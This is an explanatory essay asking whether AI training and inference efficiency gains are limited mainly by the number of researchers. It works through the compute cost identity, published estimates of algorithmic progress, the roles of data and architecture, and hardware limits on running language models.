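# Low-hanging fruit in AI performance: are speed and efficiency gains limited mainly by the number of researchers?

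## What is being claimed, and in what units are gains measured?

Training and running a modern AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers first train the model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) until it predicts its training data well. Then they run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Both stages use thousands of specialised chips, and both can be made cheaper by better training methods, better-written programs or smaller models that do the same job. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye, writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 each year. But prices reflect cheaper chips, better software and sellers' margins, so we can't tell from that figure alone how much of the fall came from new ideas.

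Some people who follow the field think AI systems could still be made much faster and cheaper to run using ideas that are easy to find (hence "low-hanging fruit"), and that these ideas go unfound mainly because so few people are looking. Some of them add that AI assistants could help by reading decades of computer science papers, picking out tricks that nobody has applied to AI systems, and trying them.

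This combines the claims that large gains remain, that researchers are the scarce input, and that AI can search for gains. Each could be false for a different reason. Today's systems may already run close to the best that their hardware allows. Or plenty of gains may remain, but researchers have more ideas than chips to test them on, so hiring more researchers would mostly add to the untested ideas. And an AI assistant might find a hundred promising tricks, none of which works in a real system. The claims therefore need different evidence. To assess the remaining gains, one compares current systems with what the hardware could do and asks how fast better methods are still arriving. To assess whether researchers are scarce, one looks at how progress responds when only headcount changes. To assess AI search, one counts the speedups that hold up when measured in a working system.

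### What a chip spends its time on

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Manufacturers rate an AI chip by its peak speed in FLOP per second, and a current chip can reach around 10^15. A small program called a kernel performs each larger task on the chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Two kernels that compute exactly the same result can differ greatly in speed.

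They differ because a chip has to move numbers from memory to its arithmetic units as well as do the arithmetic. The rate at which it can move them is its memory bandwidth. Peak arithmetic speed has grown far faster than memory bandwidth for two decades, so the arithmetic units are often idle until data arrives.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the chip must read all the model's parameters. If the model has 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, and the chip reads 3.5 terabytes per second, this takes 20 milliseconds. The arithmetic for each token is roughly two FLOP per parameter, which takes 0.14 milliseconds if the chip peaks at 10^15 FLOP per second. A single user therefore gets at most 50 tokens a second, and the chip's utilisation, the share of its peak arithmetic speed that a program reaches, is 0.7%.

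If 64 users share the chip, one reading of the parameters serves all of them. The arithmetic for 64 tokens takes 9 milliseconds and can be done during the 20 milliseconds that the reading takes. Throughput, the total output per second, rises from 50 tokens to 3,200. Latency, the time that one user waits, hardly changes, though in practice it gets somewhat worse because each user's conversation also takes up memory and bandwidth. Past about 140 users, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and every extra user slows everybody down. It therefore matters whether a claim that a model runs "ten times faster" refers to throughput or latency.

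### The cost identity

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimate how much arithmetic went into a model by multiplying the training time, the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation. Turned round, the same relation gives the time that a training run takes:

$$\text{training time} = \frac{\text{FLOP needed}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

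This holds by definition, so arguments about AI efficiency are about which term changed. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, gives typical utilisation in large training runs as 30–50%. Memory bottlenecks and network delays between chips account for the rest. The same document gives a rule for the numerator, which is that a standard language model needs roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token of training data: about two to run the token through the model and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

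A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data thus needs about 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, delivers 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation, the utilisation that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also assumes for its projections. Training on this cluster takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

A better training method then halves the arithmetic needed to reach the same capability, to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Better kernels raise utilisation from 40% to 50%, so the cluster delivers 5 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Training now takes one million seconds, or 11.6 days, which is 2.5 times faster than before. The method contributes a factor of 2 and the kernels a factor of 1.25. If the developer rents its chips by the hour, the bill also falls by a factor of 2.5.

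Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so kernel work on this cluster could never have given more than a 2.5× gain in total. With utilisation at 50%, at most a further 2× remains, however many people work on it. The identity puts no such limit on reductions in the FLOP count. Ten halvings would leave the run needing about a thousandth of the original arithmetic, though there is no guarantee that another halving is possible at any given point.

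Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that all work that tunes a given training setup to given hardware has a ceiling. As a second example, he notes that developers can speed up chips by storing numbers with fewer bits, which raises the peak speed in the identity, but they can't go below one bit.

Published utilisation figures are consistent with a capped quantity. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed the utilisation of well-known training runs between 2019 and 2025, and it ranges from 30% to 55% with no clear upward trend. (The commenter says an AI model drafted most of the comment; most of its numbers fall inside Epoch AI's range.) In a separate analysis of frontier models, Epoch AI found weak evidence of a rise, small enough to leave out. Larger clusters lose more time to communication, so a team has to keep improving its software just to stop utilisation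 from falling. Byrnes imagines a company whose utilisation drops from 60% to 40% when it adds chips, and whose engineers then bring it back to 60%. Counting that recovery as a 1.5× software gain would be double counting if the new chips had already been counted at 60%.

Large gains can be possible even when there is a limit to the total. In the 70-billion-parameter example, one user kept the chip at 0.7% utilization, and sharing the chip among users raised output 64-fold. Byrnes guesses that tuning might yield a 20× gain over a slapdash first version of a training setup, and perhaps 3× even many months later. But he doesn't believe such work can keep delivering tenfold gains every two years.

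The terms of the identity also affect one another. Suppose a new method halves the arithmetic but moves nearly as much data, so utilisation drops from 40% to 25%. The speedup is then 1.25×, instead of the 2× it would be at constant utilisation.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure efficiency gains with the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old method's result. If the old method reaches some test score after 8 × 10^22 FLOP and the new one reaches the same score after 2 × 10^22, the gain is 4. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so a compute-equivalent gain of 4 is a fourfold rise in algorithmic efficiency.

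*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses the gain as a function of scale. If the old method uses compute *C* and the new one matches it with *C*/*f*(*C*), the gain at that scale is *f*(*C*). This gain can vary with scale. A method might be worth 4× in a small experiment and 10× in a training run a hundred times larger, so its gain can only be given for a particular scale.

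A 2× improvement and a 3× improvement don't necessarily combine to make 6×. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on small versions of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, by replacing four components with older versions. Multiplying the individual gains gives 3.55×, but the measured combined gain was 1.33×, or 2.7× on another way of reading the training curves. They suggest this is because parts of a system suit each other, just as a Model T engine may do worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T. So even the uncapped term in the identity grows more slowly than a list of published improvements would suggest.

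Compute-equivalent gain also leaves out everything in the denominator. FlashAttention, a kernel that avoids unnecessary memory reads and writes, computes the Transformer's attention step faster without changing the FLOP count. Its compute-equivalent gain is therefore 1, even though, according to Byrnes, it made some training setups three times faster in wall-clock time.

### Elasticity

None of these units includes the number of researchers. Relating gains to that number requires a measure from economics called elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers hires ten more, and its yearly output of improvements rises by 0.8%. The elasticity of output with respect to researchers is then 0.8. If it stays at 0.8, doubling the researchers multiplies yearly output by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. If the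 elasticity were 0.2, doubling the researchers would multiply output by only about 1.15.

The claim that researchers are the scarce input means that the elasticity for researchers is high, and higher than the elasticity for experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas.

Anson Ho uses a slightly different elasticity in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His input is cumulative research effort, meaning all the work the field has ever done, and his output is efficiency itself. If doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency, the elasticity is 1; if it quadruples efficiency, the elasticity is 2. Doubling the number of researchers doesn't immediately double cumulative effort. A field that has had 1,000 researchers for ten years has accumulated 10,000 person-years, and if it hires another 1,000, it will take five years to double that total instead of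 ten.

The historical record rarely shows one input changing while the others stay fixed, because AI developers have hired people and bought chips at the same time. Ho notes that existing models of research output either count research effort as the only input or combine it with experimental compute, and that he knows of none that explicitly accounts for the growth of training runs. If some methods work better at larger scale, such models overstate researchers' contribution by including gains that came from bigger clusters.

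### Two schools of thought

An older disagreement lies behind the claim about low-hanging fruit, and Byrnes describes it at the end of his post. One school holds that people working in machine learning very quickly get near the maximum efficiency their data and hardware allow for whatever they are trying to do. Byrnes excludes paradigm shifts, where people start doing something different. He loosely associates this school with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and software tools of 2017, could plausibly have come close to the state of the art in about three years. That would be 60 person-years of work to nearly match what took the field a generation.

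The other school holds that very many improvements remain to be found, that finding them takes many thousands of person-years, and that together they improve performance by orders of magnitude.

If the ceiling is near, doubling Christiano's 20 students to 40 would let them finish in 18 months, but they would reach the same ceiling. After that, the extra researchers would find little until new chips or new data raised it. Measured over a decade, the elasticity of gains with respect to the number of researchers would be close to zero.

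On the other view, doubling the number of researchers keeps making progress faster. Suppose a hundredfold efficiency gain takes 10,000 person-years of work, with each person-year adding the same percentage gain. A thousand researchers would finish in ten years, with efficiency growing about 1.6× a year, and two thousand would finish in five, at about 2.5× a year. This assumes the work can be divided cleanly among twice as many people, which may not be true. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of automated researchers could run into limits on how well anyone can divide, coordinate and recombine their work.

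Byrnes leans towards the first school and thinks the history of language models supports it, if his account of past gains is right. He calls that a big "if" and says the evidence isn't terribly strong either way. He also warns that he wrote the post quickly and has never trained a language model.

The low-hanging fruit claim depends on the large stock of gains that the second school describes, but a stock that takes thousands of person-years to collect doesn't fit the usual meaning of the term. The two ideas are compatible only if the stock consists of many separate gains that each take little work, or if the easiest gains come first and provide most of the value. If the easiest gains come first, doubling the staff would bring a burst of progress and then a slowdown, which for a few years would look the same as approaching a limit on possible gains.

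Disappointing results from hiring more researchers would not settle the matter in favour of the first school either. If a field doubled its researchers and improvements came no faster, there might be nothing left to find, or the new researchers might be waiting for chips. Distinguishing these explanations requires giving the same researchers more compute for experiments and checking whether improvements then come faster.

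## How large have past gains in training efficiency been, and what produced them?

Without that experiment, the best evidence is the historical record. The compute needed to reach a given result has fallen steeply since 2012. Several groups have measured the decline, and a few have also tried to work out which inventions caused it. The causes matter because a thousandfold gain made up of a hundred small tricks would be a much better argument for hiring more researchers than one made up of two big changes.

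### Estimates of the yearly rate

The simplest way to measure gains in training efficiency is to fix a test score and find the training run that reaches it with the least arithmetic each year. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), using the score of AlexNet, a program that set a record for recognising photographs in 2012. By 2019, training a program to match AlexNet took 44 times less arithmetic, which means that efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, or grown about 1.7× a year.

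In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. They attributed part of each fall in loss to bigger models and more training data, and the rest to the passage of time, which stands in for better methods. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8× a year. Gundlach and colleagues give the cumulative gain as 22,000×.

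Using the date as a stand-in for methods assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any one time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could bias the result in either direction. For instance, if the labs with the best methods also train the biggest models, the fit can't fully separate the effect of methods from the effect of model size, and the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho, in Epoch AI's 2026 review of the evidence, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

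A later estimate uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Any single benchmark becomes too easy within a few years, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into one capability scale covering 179 models. They then assumed that a model's capability score *S* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

$$S = k \log F + b$$

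Here *k* is how much capability rises for each unit increase in log *F*, where *F* is training compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the same capability can be reached with log *F* lower by Δ*b*/*k*, so the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). Their central values, Δ*b* = 0.297 and *k* = 0.168, give a reduction of about 6× a year.

The result is very sensitive to *k*, because *k* is the denominator of an exponent. To estimate it, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size. They had enough data for three, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. Llama 2 gives *k* = 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives *k* = 0.12 and a rate of 20× a year. A lower *k* means that extra compute adds less capability, so better methods have to explain more of the improvement. The researchers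 couldn't explain Llama 3.1's low value, but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The paper estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. For each of several levels, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median slope is a 16× reduction a year, and the mean, weighted by judgement, is 60×.

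Such lines often pass through only a handful of models, and some are implausibly steep. One fit Ho mentions in his review gave 30,000× a year. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release with around a fifth of the training compute, which would be an annual rate of 5^12, or roughly 240 million×. After reviewing these estimates, Ho's own best guess is 10× a year, though he makes clear that this number is a rough judgment.

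| Estimate | Models covered | What counts as equal capability | Fall in compute per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's score on photographs | 1.7× | – |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | loss | 2.8× | 1.5–64× (recalculated on newer data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | up to 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | 2023–2025 | one index of benchmarks | 16–60× | 2–200× around an overall guess of 20× |
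| Epoch AI's review, 2026 | judgement from published estimates | mainly benchmarks | 10× | 2–50× |

Much of the spread comes from measuring different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text. The benchmark estimates also include some of the gains from post-training, when developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers. Ho's review credits early reasoning models alone with a gain of roughly 10× on some science and mathematics tests. Developers can also train specifically for the benchmarks, which inflates the measured rate, though Ho guesses that the effect is modest.

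Estimates also depend on which models are compared. Ho and colleagues estimated gains of 6× a year from the most capable models at each date, but 9× from the ones with the best methods for their compute. They left out distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger "teacher" model. Estimates usually count only the small model's training compute, so distillation looks like a huge efficiency gain. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability for 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

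Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that published rates still differ by an order of magnitude. In the paper's simulations of whether AI research could accelerate itself, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer. "Several times a year" is about as much as the evidence supports for recent models measured on benchmarks, and the rate measured by loss alone could be considerably lower.

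Even the moderate estimates are hard to reconcile with what engineers changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10× a year, training efficiency would have improved nearly a millionfold. But Ho points out that the two models' algorithms don't look very different. He thinks the gain came partly from better training data and partly from a few improvements that helped more as training runs got bigger.

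### Taking the gains apart

Gundlach and colleagues made the most direct attempt to trace the gains to particular inventions. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a system to see how much it contributes. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and measured the compute-equivalent gain from each replacement at a fixed loss.

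Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) made training 1.17× more efficient, and a newer way of encoding word order made it 1.44× more efficient. Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main computation instead of after it gave a 1.87× gain. Replacing an older rule for adjusting the parameters during training with AdamW gave a 1.67× gain. Switching between common schedules for the size of those adjustments changed efficiency by less than 5%.

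They also compared the full set of changes with an LSTM, the standard design for language models before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, whereas a Transformer can relate all the tokens to one another at once. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, gives a predicted improvement of 21.7×. The measured improvement was 7.9×, a shortfall like the one in their test of four components.

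The researchers took rough figures from other papers for three further kinds of improvement that were hard to test at this size. They put mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, at about 2×. Better datasets might give 3×, and better ways of splitting text into tokens 1.6×. Together with the improvements they tested, these multiply to about 76×, which is 290 times smaller than the 22,000× they were trying to explain.

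To look for the missing factor, they trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, with up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. In each family, the loss *L* fell towards a floor of 1.9 as a power of the compute *C*:

$$L - 1.9 = A \, C^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so the Transformer improved faster as compute grew. A Transformer with its post-2017 components replaced by older ones had an exponent of 0.089. The original switch to the Transformer therefore accounts for about 0.022 of the 0.026 increase, and six years of refinements added about 0.004.

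Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain grows in proportion to *C*^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about *C*^0.28, where *C* is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. Extrapolating to the compute of 2017 gives a gain of about 77×.

A second change, in how developers split compute between model size and training data, also mattered more at large scale. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a bigger model on less data or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that put most of any extra compute into size. With 100 times the compute, the model should be about 29 times as big but see only about 3.5 times as much data. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, found that size and data should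 grow equally, which would mean about ten times as much of each. Kaplan's rule came from experiments on small models, where it does little harm, but developers who followed it wasted more compute as they scaled up.

### Why scale-dependent gains look like steady progress

Suppose a new training method arrives in 2018, when the largest training run uses 10^20 FLOP. At that size, the old method needs ten times as much compute as the new one to do equally well. Suppose also that this advantage doubles for every tenfold increase in compute, which is roughly how the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew. Developers then multiply their compute by ten every two years and change nothing else.

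| Year | Compute actually used (FLOP) | Compute the old method would need (FLOP) | Gain over the old method | Gain over the 2018 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10^20 | 10^21 | 10× | 1× |
| 2020 | 10^21 | 2 × 10^22 | 20× | 1× |
| 2022 | 10^22 | 4 × 10^23 | 40× | 1× |
| 2024 | 10^23 | 8 × 10^24 | 80× | 1× |

An analyst who compares each new model with the old method finds efficiency doubling every two years, or growing by 41% a year, even though nobody has discovered anything since 2018. A laboratory that stayed at 10^20 FLOP throughout would still have its original 10× efficiency gain.

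Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with their own figures for a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use mixture-of-experts. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at 2× that of ordinary Transformers, a growth rate of zero. An estimate of progress therefore means little unless it names the older method used as the baseline.

### The reconstructed record

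Gundlach and colleagues extend the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, and estimate a total gain of 3,360× since 2012. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes 352×, the correction of Kaplan's rule 3.7×, and all the scale-independent improvements together 2.6×. Because these factors multiply, their shares add up only on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%.

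The total gain is about 2.1× a year, which leaves it short of the full 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. The gap might come from better data, many small untested improvements, or errors in the exponents.

This reconstruction extrapolates from small models. The largest LSTM runs used around 10^17 FLOP, so the curves have to hold for another five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the estimated total gain ranges from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves fixed to the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP. The statistical error on each exponent is tiny. The bigger worry is that researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Still, the two large changes accounted for most of the measured gain in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

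The 2.6× for everything else is also uncertain. A commenter on a related post points out that the nanoGPT project made much the same modern improvements to a 124-million-parameter model and gained about 10×, which suggests that their effect may be underestimated in small tests. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that mixture-of-experts is scale-dependent, which would add a third large change to the list. It cites one estimate of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another of 20× at 10^20.

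Forethought also calculates how much efficiency would have risen between 2017 and 2025 if compute had not grown, using figures that differ somewhat from those in the paper's latest version. Efficiency rises 21,400× with the compute that developers actually used, but only 155× with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, and nearly all of that smaller gain comes from the switch to Transformers.

### Byrnes's categories and Amodei's 4× a year

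In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes builds on these results and divides what people call algorithmic progress into five categories. He credits one of them, improvements to the core learning algorithm, with the Transformer itself and probably less than another 10× gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He bases this estimate on 2–3× for mixture-of-experts, under 1.5× for a few other components that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and perhaps 2× for tricks they left out.

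Another category is inventions that let models handle long texts. The original Transformer needed so much memory for long inputs that utilisation fell almost to zero, and later designs cut that need. Byrnes thinks these inventions are very important but doesn't know how to quantify them. Two more categories are tuning for particular hardware, which has the ceiling described earlier, and better data. The last category includes changes such as training on human feedback or teaching models to reason at length. Efficiency can't capture these changes because they give a model new abilities.

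Byrnes's accounting conflicts with an estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei wrote in 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds "compute multipliers", many around 1.2×, some around 2× and a few around 10×. He put the overall gain at perhaps 4× a year, up from 1.68× in a paper his team published in 2020. Byrnes takes this to imply a total gain of at least 3,000× over the roughly seven years Amodei has worked on Transformers, and finds that impossible to believe.

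Byrnes's main explanation is double counting. One example is engineers recovering utilisation that was lost in the move to a bigger cluster. He also imagines a company that buys chips with fast support for lower-precision numbers, adapts its training method to them, and cuts costs by a factor of 1.3. The company may record this as an algorithmic gain, but an outsider who tracks the price of computing will already have counted it as better hardware. Multiplying the rates of algorithmic and hardware improvement then counts the same gain twice.

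Amodei's wording gives this charge some support. Just before giving 4× as today's figure, he says the older 1.68× left out hardware and efficiency, so the 4× probably covers more than a compute-equivalent gain does. But he also says the rate has sped up. If it rose steadily from 1.68× to 4× over seven years, the total would be about 800×, well below 3,000× but still far more than Byrnes can find in the core algorithm. Byrnes rejects this reading, though he admits he feels odd correcting Amodei. Amodei can see unpublished methods that outsiders can't, but his company has a commercial interest in how its progress looks.

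### How much of the progress is data?

Some of what Amodei calls compute multipliers may be improvements in training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that data explains a large share of the progress credited to algorithms. His main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than the older Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training set-up. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and benchmark-style multiple-choice questions. He also cites the revenue of two training-data suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, which each take in around $1 billion a year, mostly, he estimates, from large AI developers.

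The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues can't settle this, because they measure loss on a single fixed dataset. Data that makes a model better at answering exam questions may not lower its loss on ordinary web text. A co-author made a similar point in the comments on Millidge's post, saying that the team doesn't claim that data explains the gains it couldn't account for.

Millidge proposed a cleaner test: train models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published training recipe and a public text collection. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The 2019 text consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text came from a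 much larger crawl of the web, filtered by a program that predicts which text will improve a model.

At 10^19 FLOP, six years of newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. A newer recipe raises benchmark scores by a similar amount whichever data the model is trained on, and adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data accounts for 88% of the variation in scores. Changing both at once reduced compute by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year, which is less than the factor of 44 from multiplying the two separate savings.

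Data's large lead is more consistent with the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues than it might seem. The comparison started from GPT-2's 2019 recipe, which already used a Transformer, so it excluded the switch to that architecture, the biggest change in the record. The remaining algorithmic gain was modest, much as Byrnes and Gundlach's team had found using other methods. Data looks dominant partly because the test uses benchmark scores, which better data can improve directly.

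The ratio probably doesn't hold for the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering helps small models most because they have little capacity to waste, whereas large models can still benefit from mediocre text. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. The experiment also left out synthetic data and material written by paid experts, and including them might raise data's share. Many improvements to training recipes were made to stop large runs from breaking down, not to save computation, so they help little at 10^19 FLOP and a great deal at 10^25.

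### What small improvements are worth

If the reconstruction is roughly right, small scale-independent improvements raised training efficiency 2.6× between 2012 and 2023, or 9% a year. If twice as many people had worked on them and found twice as many, with no overlap, the gain would have been 6.8×, and overall efficiency would have grown about 2.3× a year instead of 2.1×. That is a small gain for twice the staff, and it would have been smaller still in practice because real improvements overlap.

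Extra researchers could still matter if they make large discoveries more likely. Eight people wrote the Transformer paper, but many others were trying other designs at the time, and nobody could have known which group would succeed. If each attempt has a small chance of producing such a discovery, twice as many attempts should produce about twice as many discoveries. Two large changes in eleven years are far too few to test this. The correction of Kaplan's rule gives less reason to hire more researchers. Byrnes notes that finding the error took a series of very expensive training runs, and that it was found soon after models had grown big enough for it to matter.

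Data work is easier to divide among many people. Thousands can write exam questions or build practice tasks at the same time, and a team can test a new way of filtering text by training a small model on the result. If data supplied most of the gain since 2019, then more workers could speed up much of the kind of progress seen recently, though many of them would be doctors and programmers writing examples, not AI researchers. However, most of the text collections in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same web crawl, and better selection from a fixed stock of text can achieve only so much.

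Amodei says companies regularly find multipliers of around 1.2×. Twenty of them would multiply to 38× if they were independent. The combined gain would be about 12× if they overlapped as much as the improvements between the LSTM and the modern Transformer did, and a little over 2× if they overlapped as much as the four Transformer components did. Even a 2× gain would halve the arithmetic in a training run, and at a company with a large computing bill, the savings could pay for many researchers. But the company would need another twenty such improvements to halve the arithmetic again.

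## How much faster could existing models run?

Developers train a model once, but a popular model then answers requests for months, and every answer uses chip time. In *Inference economics of language models*, Ege Erdil (2025) says that the total cost of running large language models has become comparable to the cost of training them, and in some cases higher. The inefficiency is also easier to see in running models than in training them.

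A model handles a request in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt in one pass (prefill). All the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the chip can read each parameter from memory and use it for every token, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. The model then writes its answer one token at a time (decoding). Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to reread the parameters for each new token.

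### The limits on one chip

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, with its 8-bit parameters, runs on a Rubin chip, the accelerator that NVIDIA now has in full production. NVIDIA lists a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second and a peak speed of 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 8-bit precision. For a single user, reading the parameters limits the chip to

$$\frac{19.2 \times 10^{12}}{70 \times 10^{9}} \approx 274 \text{ tokens per second}$$

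while the arithmetic alone would allow

$$\frac{17.5 \times 10^{15}}{2 \times 70 \times 10^{9}} = 125{,}000 \text{ tokens per second.}$$

Total output would reach the higher figure if 456 users shared the chip, but each user would still wait 3.65 milliseconds per token.

In practice, batching usually falls short of that figure. To avoid repeating work, the model keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation, and the chip has to re-read each user's cache at every step. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives the size of Llama 3 70B's cache at 16-bit precision as 1.3 gigabytes after about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes after 128,000. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for about 160 of the shorter conversations or five of the longer ones once the model is loaded. PagedAttention and similar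 methods reduce the memory that these caches waste, but the caches still have to be stored.

Counting only the time for memory reads, the 4,000-token conversations would run as follows:

| Users sharing the chip | Time per token (ms) | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 269 | 269 | 0.2% |
| 32 | 5.9 | 170 | 5,400 | 4% |
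| 160 | 14.8 | 67 | 10,800 | 9% |

Even with its memory full, the chip uses less than a tenth of its arithmetic capacity. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) reaches a similar figure for a smaller model on an older chip, where the arithmetic units are idle for more than 90% of each step if the service aims for 100 milliseconds per token. So low utilisation in decoding is weak evidence of bad software, because even perfect software would have to move the same data.

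To reduce latency, a company can split the model across several chips, each of which reads only its own part. The chips then have to exchange results many times per token. Erdil's simplest formula for the time per token is

$$t = 2nh\,(\sqrt{G} - 1) + \frac{M}{G B}$$

where *n* is the number of exchanges per token, *h* is the delay for one hop between chips (about a microsecond), *G* is the number of chips, *M* is the model's size in bytes and *B* is the bandwidth of each chip. Adding chips shortens the reading time but lengthens the exchanges. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits on NVIDIA's older H100 chips, the best number is 26 chips, which gives 234 tokens per second. About 60% of the time then goes on communication. With Rubin's bandwidth, an 8-bit model and the same hop delay, the formula gives a best speed of roughly 650 tokens per second on five chips.

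Erdil compared these limits with the speeds of real services. In 2024 the fastest provider using NVIDIA chips ran Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second, so perfect tuning could have made it at most 1.6 times faster. The smaller Llama 3 8B had more room for improvement, since it ran at 400 tokens per second and its limit was 966. He expects the true limits to be somewhat lower because the formula relies on optimistic assumptions about communication.

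There is more room for speedup when a model serves a single user, such as a robot, a case that research on serving models mostly ignores. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in this setting. An inexpensive L4 chip reached 81% of its peak bandwidth, but an H100 reached only 27%. The paper attributes this to the delay each time the main processor launches a kernel, which matters more on a chip that finishes each kernel sooner. Removing that delay entirely would make the H100 up to 3.7 times faster. The larger potential gain in a neglected case fits the low-hanging fruit claim rather well, though the gain still has a known limit.

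### Quantisation

Quantisation means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, so the chip has less to read. Patel and Singh calculate that going from 16 bits to 4 raises the maximum speed for a single user of a 70-billion-parameter model on an H100 from 24 to 96 tokens per second. By their reckoning, NVIDIA took two generations of chips to raise bandwidth by about the same factor. Established methods can reduce parameters to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy, and one of them can quantise a 175-billion-parameter model in a few GPU-hours.

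The gain from storing parameters at 4 bits depends on how much else the chip has to read. In the Rubin example, 4-bit parameters nearly double the speed for a single user. With 160 users, the caches account for three quarters of the reading, so 4-bit parameters speed up each step by only 14%. Storing the caches at 4 bits as well would raise the speedup to 3.2×.

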